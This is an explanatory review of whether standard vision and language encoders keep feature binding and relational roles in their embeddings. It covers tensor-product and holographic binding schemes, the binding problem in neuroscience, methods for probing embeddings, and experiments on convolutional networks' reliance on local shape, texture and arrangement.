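# Do standard vision and language encoders represent relations and bindings?

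## What does it mean for an embedding to keep relations and bindings?

An encoder is a neural network that maps an image or a text to one or more vectors (fixed-length lists of numbers), called embeddings. Search engines compare the embedding of a query with those of documents, classifiers predict a label from the embedding of a photograph, and many systems that answer questions about pictures pass the output of an image encoder to a language model. The later stages of these systems usually cannot access the original input, so they cannot recover what the embedding leaves out.

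An embedding can keep the content of an input but lose its structure. The sentences "the dog chases the cat" and "the cat chases the dog" contain the same words. A picture of a red square next to a blue circle contains the same colours and shapes as a picture of a blue square next to a red circle. A *feature* is a property of an input, such as red or square. A representation that records which features are present, but not how they combine, is a *bag of features* (for text, a bag of words). A *role* is an entity's place in a relation, such as the one who chases. *Binding* means recording which features belong to the same object, or which entity fills which role. Researchers disagree about how far standard encoders bind, and the disagreement grew out of earlier work in neuroscience.

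### How encoders combine information

A convolutional network slides small filters over an image. A filter is a grid of weights, often three by three. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the values underneath, adds up the products and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. It uses the same weights at every position, so the output is a map of where the filter's pattern occurs. The next layer applies its own filters to these maps. After two three-by-three layers, each position depends on a five-by-five area of the image, and after many layers, on a large part of it. Many networks then average each map over all positions, a step called pooling, to get one vector for the whole image. Averaging discards where each feature was, unless earlier layers have encoded the arrangement in the features.

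A recurrent network processes a sentence one word at a time. At each word, it combines its current state vector with the word's embedding to produce the next state, using the same weights at every step. The last state often serves as the vector for the whole sentence. Word order can affect that vector because early words pass through more updates than late ones, but the design doesn't guarantee that this effect is enough to tell who did what to whom.

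A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are patches of an image or pieces of text, and represents each one as a vector. It adds position information at the start because self-attention, the operation that follows, otherwise ignores order. In every layer, self-attention computes a query, a key and a value vector from each token. The match between one token's query and another token's key determines the attention weight, which is how much of the second token's value goes into the first token's new vector. Training fixes the matrices that produce queries, keys and values, but the network recomputes the attention weights for every input.

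A *token representation* is the vector that a transformer holds for one patch or one piece of text. A *summary vector* is a single vector for a whole image or sentence. An encoder makes it by pooling or takes it from an extra token added for the purpose. A set of token representations can keep two objects separate by holding them in different vectors. In a summary vector, everything shares the same coordinates, so any separation has to come from how the encoder represents the information.

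### Grouping, attributes and roles

"Relational structure" covers several kinds of information, and an encoder can record some without the others. Grouping is which parts form one object, such as which wheels and handlebar belong to the same bicycle. Attribute binding is which properties belong to which object, as with the colours of the square and the circle. Role binding is which entity fills which place in a relation, as with the dog and the cat.

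Role binding requires an embedding to record which role each object plays in a relation, as well as which items belong together. Grouping red with square is enough to represent a red square, but grouping dog, cat and chasing does not specify which animal is chasing the other. An encoder might therefore bind every colour to the right shape and still not record which shape is above the other.

### The red square in numbers

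Suppose an encoder uses four unit vectors: red is (1, 0, 0, 0), blue is (0, 1, 0, 0), square is (0, 0, 1, 0) and circle is (0, 0, 0, 1). The simplest way to represent a scene is to add the vectors of everything in it. "Red square, blue circle" and "blue square, red circle" then both become (1, 1, 1, 1), so no later stage, however powerful, can distinguish them. The problem doesn't arise when a scene has only one object. Red plus square is (1, 0, 1, 0), and the red can only belong to the square. Critics of CLIP, a pair of encoders trained to give matching images and captions similar vectors, have suspected that it confuses scenes in a similar way.

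If the encoder instead holds one token representation per object, the first scene is the pair (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1), and the second is the pair (0, 1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 1). The pairs differ, so the tokens keep the binding. Averaging the tokens gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) for both scenes, so pooling destroys the binding.

A nonlinear step before pooling can preserve the pairing. Suppose each token has a fifth coordinate equal to red plus square minus one, or zero where that is negative. This coordinate is 1 for a red square and 0 for every other object here, so after averaging it is 0.5 for the first scene and 0 for the second. However, this method requires a coordinate reserved for one particular combination.

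Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, turned this idea into a general method. He describes a structure as a set of *fillers*, each bound to a role. To bind a filler to a role, one takes the outer product of their vectors, which is the table of all products of one number from the filler with one number from the role. To represent several bindings at once, one adds the tables. In the example colours can be the fillers, with the two shapes in place of roles. Since colours and shapes now have separate spaces, two numbers each are enough: red is (1, 0), blue is (0, 1), square is (1, 0) and circle is (0, 1). The sums are then:

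| | "Red square, blue circle": square | circle | "Blue square, red circle": square | circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| blue | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The two matrices differ. Multiplying a scene's matrix by the vector for square picks out the matrix's first column, which gives the colour of the square. The result is (1, 0), or red, for the first scene and (0, 1), or blue, for the second.

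Each vector in the example has a single 1, but the method also works when the vectors overlap. Let circle be (0.6, 0.8), which still has length one but is now partly similar to square. The matrix for "red square, blue circle" then has the rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and multiplying it by square gives (1, 0.6), which is red with an intrusion of blue. Smolensky shows that for vectors of equal length the intrusion equals the cosine of the angle between the two roles, here 0.6. He also shows that it can be removed by multiplying instead by a vector whose dot product with square is 1 and with circle is 0. Here that vector is (1, −0.75), and the result is exactly (1, 0). Such vectors exist whenever the roles are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Read-back is then exact as long as each role has only one filler.

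That last condition limits what can serve as a role. If shape is the role, then for a large red square and a small blue square, red, blue, large and small all attach to "square", and the total is the same as for a large blue square and a small red one. Telling two squares apart requires a separate role for each object or each location.

### Who chases whom

Let dog be (1, 0) and cat (0, 1), and let the roles of chaser and chased also be (1, 0) and (0, 1). "Dog chases cat" is then dog ⊗ chaser + cat ⊗ chased, where ⊗ is the outer product. This gives a matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), while "cat chases dog" gives one with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). Multiplying the matrix by the chaser vector returns dog for the first sentence and cat for the second. Multiplying it by the dog vector returns the role that the dog fills.

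Adding the representations of two events can also create confusion. The sum of the matrices for "dog chases cat" and "boy chases girl" contains two chasers and two chased but doesn't record who chased whom, so it equals the sum for "dog chases girl" and "boy chases cat". Smolensky gives a similar example with strings of letters: "ab" together with "cd" is indistinguishable from "ad" together with "cb" if the roles are first and second position. The pairs become distinct if the roles depend on context, such as "followed by b". Depending on the choice of roles, a representation can thus keep the bindings within one event but lose the information about which event each binding belongs to when events are combined.

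### What binding costs, and a compressed version

The tensor product of a filler with *n* numbers and a role with *m* numbers is a table of *n* × *m* numbers. Recovering each filler exactly requires at least as many role dimensions as there are roles in use, so ten roles with fillers of 512 numbers need at least 5,120 entries. If the roles are also vectors of 512 numbers, the table has 262,144 entries. Each level of nesting multiplies the size again, so the number of dimensions grows exponentially with depth. In "the boy thinks that the dog chases the cat", for example, the tensor product for "the dog chases the cat" has to fill a role in a larger one.

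*Holographic Reduced Representations* (Plate, 1995) objects mainly to this growth and proposes circular convolution, a binding operation that keeps the size constant. It takes two vectors *c* and *x* of *n* numbers each and returns a vector *t* of the same size, with *t*ⱼ = Σₖ *c*ₖ*x*ⱼ₋ₖ, where the subscripts wrap around at the end. For *n* = 3, the first entry is *c*₀*x*₀ + *c*₂*x*₁ + *c*₁*x*₂. The operation amounts to filling in Smolensky's table and adding its entries along wrapped diagonals, which in this example turns nine products into three sums.

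Compression makes retrieval approximate. Circular correlation, the counterpart of the binding operation, recovers a noisy version of the filler from the combined vector and the role. A separate clean-up memory, which stores every known vector, then returns the closest one. The scheme works because a stored vector only has to be recognisable among the known ones, which takes far less information than reconstructing it exactly. It also requires vectors whose entries look random and independent, and it becomes more reliable as the vectors get longer. Plate estimates that three pairs drawn from 1,024 known items contain slightly less than 60 bits, which fit easily in a vector of 512 numbers.

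In this notation, "Mark ate the fish" is the sum of a vector for eating, the eater role convolved with Mark, and the eaten role convolved with the fish. The result has as many dimensions as the vector for Mark alone, so it can fill a role in "Hunger caused Mark to eat the fish". However, convolution gives the same result in either order, so when an event is nested inside others of the same type, the agent of the object can be confused with the object of the agent.

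Plate's scheme shows that, in principle, a single summary vector of ordinary length can hold several bindings, provided that one process writes them in a suitable code and another can read it. Neither Plate nor Smolensky claimed that training alone would lead a network to such a code, though there is later evidence that some trained recurrent networks learn representations close to tensor products.

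### The binding problem in brains

The worry about bags of features began with models of perception. In *Binding in Models of Perception and Brain Function*, von der Malsburg retells a 1961 example from Frank Rosenblatt, who devised the perceptron, an early neural network. A visual system has four neurons. One responds to a triangle anywhere in view, one to a square anywhere in view, one to any object in the upper half, and one to any object in the lower half. An output neuron meant to report a square in the upper half can only check whether the "square" and "upper" neurons are both active. When a triangle is in the upper half and a square is in the lower half, all four neurons fire, so the output neuron wrongly reports a square in the upper half.

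People make the same mistake under pressure. In *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention*, Treisman and Gelade (1980) proposed that the visual system registers colours, orientations and other simple features in parallel across the whole field, but needs focused attention, one location at a time, to join them into objects. In one experiment, six people searched cards of up to 30 letters for a green T among brown Ts and green Xs. Search time rose linearly with the number of letters, which fits a scan of about 60 milliseconds per item. When they searched for a blue letter or an S, which they could identify by a single feature, each extra letter added only about 3 milliseconds on cards that contained a target.

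The theory also predicts that viewers will combine features wrongly when they have no time to focus attention. Treisman and Schmidt (1982), in *Illusory Conjunctions in the Perception of Objects*, call these errors illusory conjunctions. Viewers who briefly glimpse blue As and red Bs quite often report a blue B or a red A. According to a later study, *Illusory conjunctions and the cerebral hemispheres*, they make this error more often than they report a colour or letter that was never there. So human vision does bind features, but binding takes time and can fail in a known way. Treisman and Gelade add that expectation can substitute for binding, which applies equally to machines. Even without paying attention, people are unlikely to see a blue sun in a yellow sky, because past experience supplies the right pairing. Correct answers about ordinary scenes are therefore weak evidence that a system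 has bound anything.

In *The Correlation Theory of Brain Function*, von der Malsburg (1981) traced the difficulties of conventional brain theory to its inability to express relations between active cells, such as that two of them represent parts of the same object. Without these relations, the features of all the objects in view merge into one indistinct whole, a problem he later named the "superposition catastrophe". He proposed that neurons representing features of the same object fire in step with each other and out of step with the rest. Standard encoders have no equivalent mechanism, because each unit outputs only a number, with no timing to carry additional information.

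The obvious alternative is to give every combination its own cell, like the fifth coordinate above. Von der Malsburg objects that the number of combinations grows too fast for this. Ten colours and ten shapes need 100 cells, and adding ten sizes and ten textures raises that to 10,000. He concedes that training a layered network can produce the combination cells a particular task needs, but the network then needs many examples, and what it learns applies to only one context. On this view, a trained encoder might bind familiar pairings well and fail on unfamiliar ones, rather than being unable to bind at all.

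### The case against standard networks

Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, applied the binding problem to modern machine learning. They argue that a failure to bind is the underlying reason neural networks generalise less well than people. In their account, a regular network's architecture and weights largely determine where information goes, and both are fixed after training. But binding has to happen anew for each input, since any scene may contain a new combination. A network that cannot reroute information to suit the input will therefore struggle to form new combinations.

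"On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks" (Greff et al., 2020) divides the problem into forming entities out of raw input (segregation), keeping them separate inside the network (representation), and using them to build inferences and relations (composition). These correspond roughly to grouping, attribute binding and role binding. The paper also describes a dilemma for plain networks, in which every unit connects to every unit of the next layer. If all objects share one set of features, the features of a red apple and a green pear add up to the same pattern as those of a green apple and a red pear. Giving each object its own set of features removes this confusion, but the network can then no longer compare the objects, because "red" in one set has nothing in common with "red" in another.

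Greff and colleagues acknowledge in their survey of remedies that widely used encoders differ from plain networks of this sort. They describe ways to give each object a "slot", a separate place in the representation, and they find slots of a kind in all the standard designs. Each position in a convolutional map is a slot for a location, so an object that moves may change slots. The successive states of a recurrent network are slots in time, though they are not fully independent because each state depends on the ones before. The survey lists self-attention models among the systems with the most flexible slots, which share a common format and are not specialized for particular content. Greff and colleagues also note that Smolensky's tensor product becomes a set of such slots when every role vector has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. By that reasoning, a row of token representations is already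 a simple tensor product, with each token's position as its role.

It is therefore unclear how much of the argument applies to transformers. The premise about fixed routing is weakest there, because attention weights change with every input. But a vision transformer has a slot for each patch, not for each object. If a dog covers forty patches, the model still has to mark them as one animal and record whether it is chasing or being chased. The argument also relies on behavioural failures, such as networks coping badly with new combinations of familiar attributes, and behaviour is an uncertain guide to what an embedding contains. A model may hold the right pairing in its vectors without using it, or lose the pairing and still guess correctly from what usually occurs together.

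## How can one test whether an embedding keeps them?

Because a model can guess familiar pairings, a test of binding needs inputs that contain the same elements and differ only in how they are combined, like the two scenes with a square and a circle. Researchers use such inputs in four main ways. They check which of two descriptions a model scores higher, measure how similar two embeddings are, train a small model to predict the pairing from an embedding, or change part of an embedding and observe the effect. These methods can give opposite results for the same encoder because they measure different things.

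### The missing bit

Suppose a scene is known to contain two objects, and red, blue, square and circle are all present. The scene could be a red square and a blue circle, or a blue square and a red circle. If both are equally likely, the uncertainty is −½ log₂ ½ − ½ log₂ ½ = 1 bit, which is all the information that binding adds to the list of features. A pure bag of features has the same vector for both scenes, so seeing the vector leaves the odds even. The vector therefore contains none of that information, however precisely it records the four features. Similarly, the words "dog", "cat" and "chases" leave one bit of uncertainty about which animal does the chasing.

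An embedding can also hold part of the bit. If it always lets one be 90% sure of the right scene, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the embedding holds 0.53 bits. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of calculation to scenes with many objects.

The calculation also shows that ordinary photographs are a weak test of binding. If yellow bananas with red apples are 99 times as common as red bananas with yellow apples, knowing the features leaves only 0.08 bits of uncertainty about the pairing. A model that doesn't encode the pairing can then be right 99% of the time by always guessing the more common one.

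### Swap tests and similarity

In a behavioural swap test, a model chooses between a correct description and one with the elements exchanged. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, gave CLIP computer-generated images of two objects, each with a correct caption and one with the attributes swapped. CLIP chooses the caption whose vector has the higher cosine similarity to the image vector. It was right 50 to 56% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. The system as a whole therefore fails the test, but the fault could lie in the image vector, the text vector or the way the two are matched. A pass can also be ambiguous, because some caption benchmarks contain swapped captions so clumsy that a model can reject them without the image.

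Comparing similarities between embeddings needs only one encoder and no training. It also avoids some of the doubts about what a trained classifier has learned by itself, as Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of methods for reading information out of language models. If "the dog chases the cat" and "the cat chases the dog" get identical vectors, the embedding has lost who chases whom, but different vectors may only reflect word order. A better test adds "the cat is chased by the dog". An embedding that keeps the roles should place this sentence closer to the first than it places the second.

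An embedding can keep the pairing even when its vectors for the two coloured scenes are very similar. If the vectors are (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0), their cosine similarity is 0.995, but the last number always identifies the scene, so the embedding holds the full bit of information about the pairing.

### Linear and quadratic probes

A probe is a small model trained to recover a given piece of information from embeddings while the encoder stays frozen. If a probe succeeds, the information is *decodable*. For an embedding *z*, a linear probe computes the score *w*·*z* + *b*, a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant, and predicts yes if the score is positive. A quadratic probe computes *z*ᵀ*Wz* + *b*, a weighted sum of products of coordinates plus a constant.

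A linear probe can fail to read a binding that the embedding fully determines, because it cannot multiply features. Suppose an embedding describes only the object on the left, with *p* = 1 for red and −1 for blue, and *q* = 1 for square and −1 for circle. The object on the right always has the other colour and the other shape. Red then belongs to the square when (*p*, *q*) is (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and to the circle when it is (1, −1) or (−1, 1). A linear probe's score is *w*₁*p* + *w*₂*q* + *b*. Its scores for the first two cases add up to 2*b*, and so do its scores for the last two. It cannot give positive scores to the first pair and negative scores to the second, so it gets at least one case wrong. A probe that can compute the product *pq* can get all four right, because *pq* is 1 in the first two cases and −1 in the others.

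Grouping raises the same difficulty. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, trained probes to tell whether two image patches, with representations *x* and *y*, belong to the same object. Their linear probe computes the score *w*·*x* + *w*·*y* + *b*, and their quadratic probe computes *x*ᵀ*Wy* + *b*. If every patch of an object had the same vector, the linear score for patches from two different objects would be the average of the two same-object scores, so it could not be low when both of those were high. In DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on images without labels, quadratic probes clearly outperformed linear ones from the middle layers onward.

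A linear probe's failure is weak evidence that a pairing is missing, because a quadratic probe may still recover it. On the summary vector of DINOv2, Huang and colleagues' linear probe recovered 0.8% of the binding information beyond the features themselves, while their quadratic probe recovered 37.9%. The linear probe's failure may still matter in practice. When CLIP compares an image with two given captions, its choice depends on a weighted sum of the image vector's coordinates, with weights that come from the caption vectors. A pairing that shows up only in products of those coordinates therefore cannot determine the choice.

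### When the probe learns the task itself

A more powerful probe can be more accurate, but some of that accuracy may come from what the probe learns in training rather than from what the embedding represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, note that if an embedding keeps everything in the input, a strong enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it. They propose a control task to measure how much a probe relies on memorisation. For part-of-speech tagging, they assign each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags at random and use that tag wherever the word occurs. Since the tags follow no linguistic rule, a probe can do well only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

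They tested this on ELMo, a recurrent language model that produces a vector for each word in its context. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and left accuracy on the real tags almost unchanged. Finding each word's grammatical head is closer to representing relations. On that task, the probe with the larger hidden layer did slightly better on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

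*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to this remedy because control tasks are unlike natural language, since "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has a single tag in the control. According to Belinkov, the same paper holds that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information a representation contains. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a method that looked like the least selective probe when measured with control tasks, though other experiments in the paper suggested the opposite. It questions the assumption that a representation cannot help with random labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead proposes measuring the length of the code needed to transmit the labels given the embeddings, so that a probe's complexity counts against it.

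This dispute is partly about two different questions. One is whether the pairing is in the vector at all, which is best tested with the strongest probe that still works on new examples. The other is whether a simple later stage could read the pairing, which calls for a probe about as simple as that stage.

### Choosing the baseline

A probe's accuracy also needs to be compared with a baseline. Li and colleagues' probe reached 90.2% on DINOv2, but always answering "different" would score 72.6%, because most pairs of patches come from different objects. A less successful encoder's 76.3% is only 3.7 points above this baseline.

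Koishigarina and colleagues trained linear probes to name the colour of a given shape from CLIP's image vectors. On scenes of two simple solids, each in one of eight colours, the probes were right 96% of the time. They report a baseline of 12%, for a guess among eight colours. A bag of features would do much better, because it narrows the choice to the colours in the picture. If each object is equally likely to be any colour, the two colours match in one scene out of eight, and the answer is certain. In the other scenes, a guess between the two colours is right half the time. That gives an accuracy of about 56%, still far below the probes' 96%.

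An untrained network is a more demanding baseline, because random weights scramble an input without necessarily erasing the information in it. In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) used probes on CLIP encoders with random weights to identify which objects, described by colour or other attributes, were present. Object accuracy was 0.71 for images and 0.60 for text, compared with 0.96 and 1.00 after training, so much of what the probe decodes does not depend on training. How much can be decoded without training varies by task, though. When Koishigarina and colleagues used probes to detect a single red sphere among green spheres and red cubes, accuracy stayed at chance for an untrained CLIP but exceeded 80% for the trained one with up to 35 objects in view.

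An encoder trained to report only a bag of features may still keep information about how those features are paired. Koishigarina and colleagues trained new encoders only to report which colours were present, yet linear probes recovered the colour of a given shape with an accuracy of 0.66 for images and 0.85 for text. Since 0.85 is far above 0.56, the text encoder must have kept much of the pairing, although its task didn't require it. Koishigarina and colleagues instead take the drop from 0.96 as confirmation that such encoders lack the structure for binding.

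### Leaks and shortcuts

Researchers usually keep some combinations out of a probe's training data so that the probe cannot memorise them. The kind of combination they hold out determines what the test can show. The scenes of coloured solids allow 192 combinations of two objects, of which Koishigarina and colleagues reserved 19 for testing. There are 24 coloured shapes, and each occurs in 16 combinations, so a red cube in a test scene has almost certainly appeared in training beside some other object. A probe can learn what red cubes have in common and recognise one beside a new object. Success on this test shows that the embedding separates red cubes from blue ones, but not that the encoder forms "red cube" by a rule that would also work for a colour and shape that never appeared together in its training data.

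Uselis and colleagues use a stricter split, in which no object in a test scene has a combination of properties that appeared in the probe's training data. But CLIP's own training data may have included many red cubes, so that combination may not be new to the encoder. A full test requires a network trained from scratch on a known set of combinations.

Some tests of new combinations don't test binding. *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings* (2025) checks whether the contributions of separate attributes add up to the embedding of an unseen combination. This is informative about a single entity, but for a scene with two objects, a bag of features would pass perfectly because it is just such a sum.

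Position can also reveal the answer. In PUG:SPAR, a set of rendered scenes with two animals, the left animal is always blue or grass-textured and the right one is always red or stone-textured, so a probe can identify an animal's attribute from its side and the general type of scene. Koishigarina and colleagues built PUG:SPARE, a version without this regularity. Linear probes on CLIP's image vectors scored 0.99 on the original and 0.95 on PUG:SPARE, which has more attributes to choose from, so the shortcut explains little of the result in this case.

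Distance has a similar effect on patches, since neighbouring patches usually belong to the same object. *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (2026) found that the same-object signal weakens steadily as two patches of an object lie further apart, which a single overall accuracy figure does not show. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a study of language models, controls for position by training a second probe after shuffling the real labels among states at the same position. Any advantage of the original probe must then come from something other than position. For image patches, one could shuffle the labels among pairs that are equally far apart.

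### Decodable and used

A probe that passes all these checks still shows only that the information is present, and the model may never use it. Belinkov describes an experiment he ran with Ravichander and Hovy in which a property had the same value in every training example, so it could not help the model with its task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the model's representations. Huang and colleagues likewise warn that their probes may find information that the model's later stages cannot access.

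Testing whether a model uses a pairing requires changing the pairing inside the model and measuring the effect on its output. Li and colleagues took the part of each DINOv2 patch vector that their probe had identified as the same-object signal and shuffled it among the patches of an image. The loss that DINOv2 minimises in training rose from 0.618 to 0.675. Accuracy at outlining individual objects fell from 35.1 to 28.2 on a standard overlap score, even though the researchers retrained the output stage. Giving all patches of an object their true shared signal raised the score to 37.0. The rise in loss is the best evidence here that the model uses the signal. The gain from the true signal is weaker evidence, because that signal gives the output stage part of the answer. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their split between features and binding is a simplification, and that they have not established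 that binding causes better performance on such tasks.

Interventions need controls, because almost any large change to a vector can lower accuracy. Uselis and colleagues estimated what each object contributes to CLIP's image vector and subtracted the contributions of the two objects in the scene. Object accuracy fell from 0.96 to 0.01. When they subtracted the contributions of mismatched objects instead, it fell only to 0.92, so the large drop was specific to the objects in the scene. But these scores came from a new probe, not from CLIP's own matching of images and captions, so the experiment shows where information can be decoded but not whether CLIP uses it. The same subtraction also lowered the untrained image encoder's accuracy from 0.71 to 0.00, so an effect of this kind does not prove that the encoder learned to bind.

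### What each result establishes

| Test | A positive result establishes | It does not establish | A negative result establishes | It does not establish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap test on behaviour | The whole system tells these inputs apart | That it binds, if odd wording or familiar pairings reveal the answer | The system does not make effective use of the pairing in this task | That the embeddings lack the pairing |
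| Similarity between embeddings | The two inputs have different vectors | That the difference reflects the pairing and not, say, word order | If the vectors are identical, the pairing is gone | If they are merely close, that the pairing is gone |
| Probe on frozen embeddings | With suitable controls, the pairing is decodable | That the model uses it, or that training put it there | This type of probe, with this much data, cannot read the pairing | That the embedding does not hold it |
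| Intervention on part of an embedding | The altered part affects the measured output | That the part carries only binding or, if a new probe supplies the output, that the model uses it | This particular change has no measurable effect on this output | That the model ignores the pairing, since other parts may also carry it |

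## Do convolutional networks represent how parts and objects are arranged?

Convolutional networks can represent arrangement, but researchers usually train them to name the main object in a photograph, a task that requires little information about arrangement. Most of the evidence comes from behavioural tests, which show more about what a network's final decision depends on than about what its internal maps contain.

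### How convolution keeps or loses position

Suppose a network has to distinguish a square above a triangle from a triangle above a square. Its first layer has one filter for squares and one for triangles, and each filter produces a map with two positions, top and bottom. For the first picture, the square map is (1, 0) and the triangle map is (0, 1). For the second, the square map is (0, 1) and the triangle map is (1, 0). The maps keep the arrangement, because a later stage can use the position of each 1 to locate the shape. Averaging each map over its positions gives 0.5 for both shapes in both pictures, so a later stage can't distinguish the pictures from the averages.

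A second layer can preserve the arrangement in the same way as the coordinate for "red square" in the earlier example. A filter that covers both positions can be selective, responding only when a square is above a triangle. Averaging then doesn't lose the arrangement, but the network needs a unit reserved for that one combination.

This works only if the filter covers both items and training gives it suitable weights. Deep networks meet the first condition because units in their last layers respond to a large part of the image. Whether training produces suitable weights depends on the task. ImageNet, the standard training collection, contains photographs in a thousand categories, and training on it rewards only the correct label. If fur and eyes identify a cat wherever they appear, a filter that records where the eyes are relative to the ears does little to improve classification.

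### Recognising photographs from separate patches

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, measured how accurately a network can classify images without any such filter. They took ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer convolutional network, and replaced most of its three-by-three filters with one-by-one filters, which don't enlarge the region of the image that affects each unit. In the resulting "BagNets", each unit of the last convolutional layer depends on a square of 9, 17 or 33 pixels a side, in an image of 224 by 224 pixels.

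A BagNet computes 2,048 features for each patch, and a linear classifier turns these into a score for every category. The network then averages the scores over all patches and converts the averages into probabilities. The result doesn't depend on where each patch lies. Brendel and Bethge point out that for such a model, a picture of five unconnected wheels would contain more evidence for "bike" than a normal photograph of a bicycle.

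A BagNet using 33-pixel patches, each about 2% of the image's area, had the correct category among its top five guesses for 87.6% of images. With 17-pixel patches, its top-five accuracy was 80.5%, equal to that of AlexNet, an early deep convolutional network. The most informative patches included fingers in front of a greenish background, which the BagNets often used to recognise the tench, a large fish that people tend to hold up for the camera.

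A network can therefore do well on ImageNet without representing any arrangement wider than 33 pixels. Ordinary networks may still represent wider arrangements, so Brendel and Bethge compared them with BagNets. The category scores of VGG-16, an older network with 16 layers, correlated at 0.88 with those of the 33-pixel BagNet. This is weak evidence that the two networks classify images in the same way, since two models that are usually right will mostly agree.

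Two other comparisons by Brendel and Bethge are more informative. In the first, they scrambled photographs with an algorithm that roughly preserves local features but destroys the layout. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, while people found the scrambled pictures much harder to recognize. In the second, they masked patches of an image one at a time and then together. In a BagNet, masking well-separated patches together lowers the score by exactly the sum of the separate losses. VGG-16 came close to this when the patches were more than about 30 pixels apart, but deeper networks showed stronger interactions between distant parts. The scrambling algorithm also doesn't work on ResNets, so the evidence that ordinary networks act as bags of features is stronger for VGG-16 than for its successors.

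### Texture, shape and tile size

In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues made the best-known argument for a related idea, that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet are biased towards texture. They used style transfer, an image-generation technique, to combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as an aeroplane with the texture of clocks. People mostly named the shape, while the networks favoured the texture.

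Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute this reading in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They object that the "texture" in these pictures includes colours and pieces of outline from the second object. The texture also fills the background, so the networks received more evidence for the texture's category than for the shape's. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape.

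In their own experiment, they removed one cue at a time and measured the loss of accuracy. They disrupted shape by cutting pictures into a grid and shuffling the tiles, reduced texture by smoothing fine detail, or removed colour. Twenty people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose among 16 categories. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the originals. EfficientNet and MobileNetV3 are convolutional designs from 2019, and ConvNeXtV2 is a more recent one.

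| | 3 × 3 tiles shuffled | 6 × 6 tiles shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5 | 21.7 | 76.1 | 85.9 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias. The claim about local shape is better supported than the claim about texture bias, because the smoothing filter left about half of the measured texture in place, so a network that depended heavily on texture could still recognise many of the smoothed pictures.

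The results show less about the arrangement of whole objects. Each tile in the six-by-six grid is about 37 pixels wide, and only about 2% of all 33-pixel windows fit entirely inside one tile. Shuffling these tiles therefore breaks up nearly every patch that the 33-pixel BagNet would use, so a bag of local features would also do badly. In the three-by-three grid, the tiles are about 75 pixels wide and over 40% of the windows remain intact. The basic ResNet-50 does slightly worse when large tiles are shuffled and much worse when small ones are, as one would expect of a network that uses structure a few dozen pixels across and depends much less on how the larger pieces fit together.

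A high score after shuffling also doesn't show that a network represents arrangement as people do. A network that ignored arrangement would tolerate shuffling too, provided the tiles were large enough to contain its features. Burgert and colleagues add that some modern training methods alter images in similar ways. Cutout, for example, blanks out squares of the training images, so a network trained with it may tolerate shuffling because it was trained on blocky images.

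Their comparison across fields shows that training data affect which features a ResNet-50 relies on. Networks trained on everyday photographs depended most on local shape, while those trained on aerial and satellite pictures depended more on texture, and those trained on medical images depended more on colour.

### Rearranged silhouettes

Silhouettes allow a cleaner test because they have no surface texture or colour. In *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape*, Baker and Elder (2022) altered animal silhouettes to keep the local features of the outline but disrupt how they fit together. In one version, they flipped the top and bottom halves relative to each other. People became worse at naming the animal when the configuration was wrong, but the networks did not. *Investigating Local and Configural Shape Processing with Steady-State Visual Evoked Potentials*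 also uses the flipped silhouettes and calls them "Frankenstein" stimuli.

This test addresses arrangement more directly than shuffled tiles do, because it leaves most of the outline intact. According to York University's statement on the study (2022), changes to training and architecture meant to make the networks more like the brain did not make them sensitive to configuration. None of the networks accurately predicted people's answers on individual trials either. Elder suggests that networks would have to learn a broader range of tasks than naming categories.

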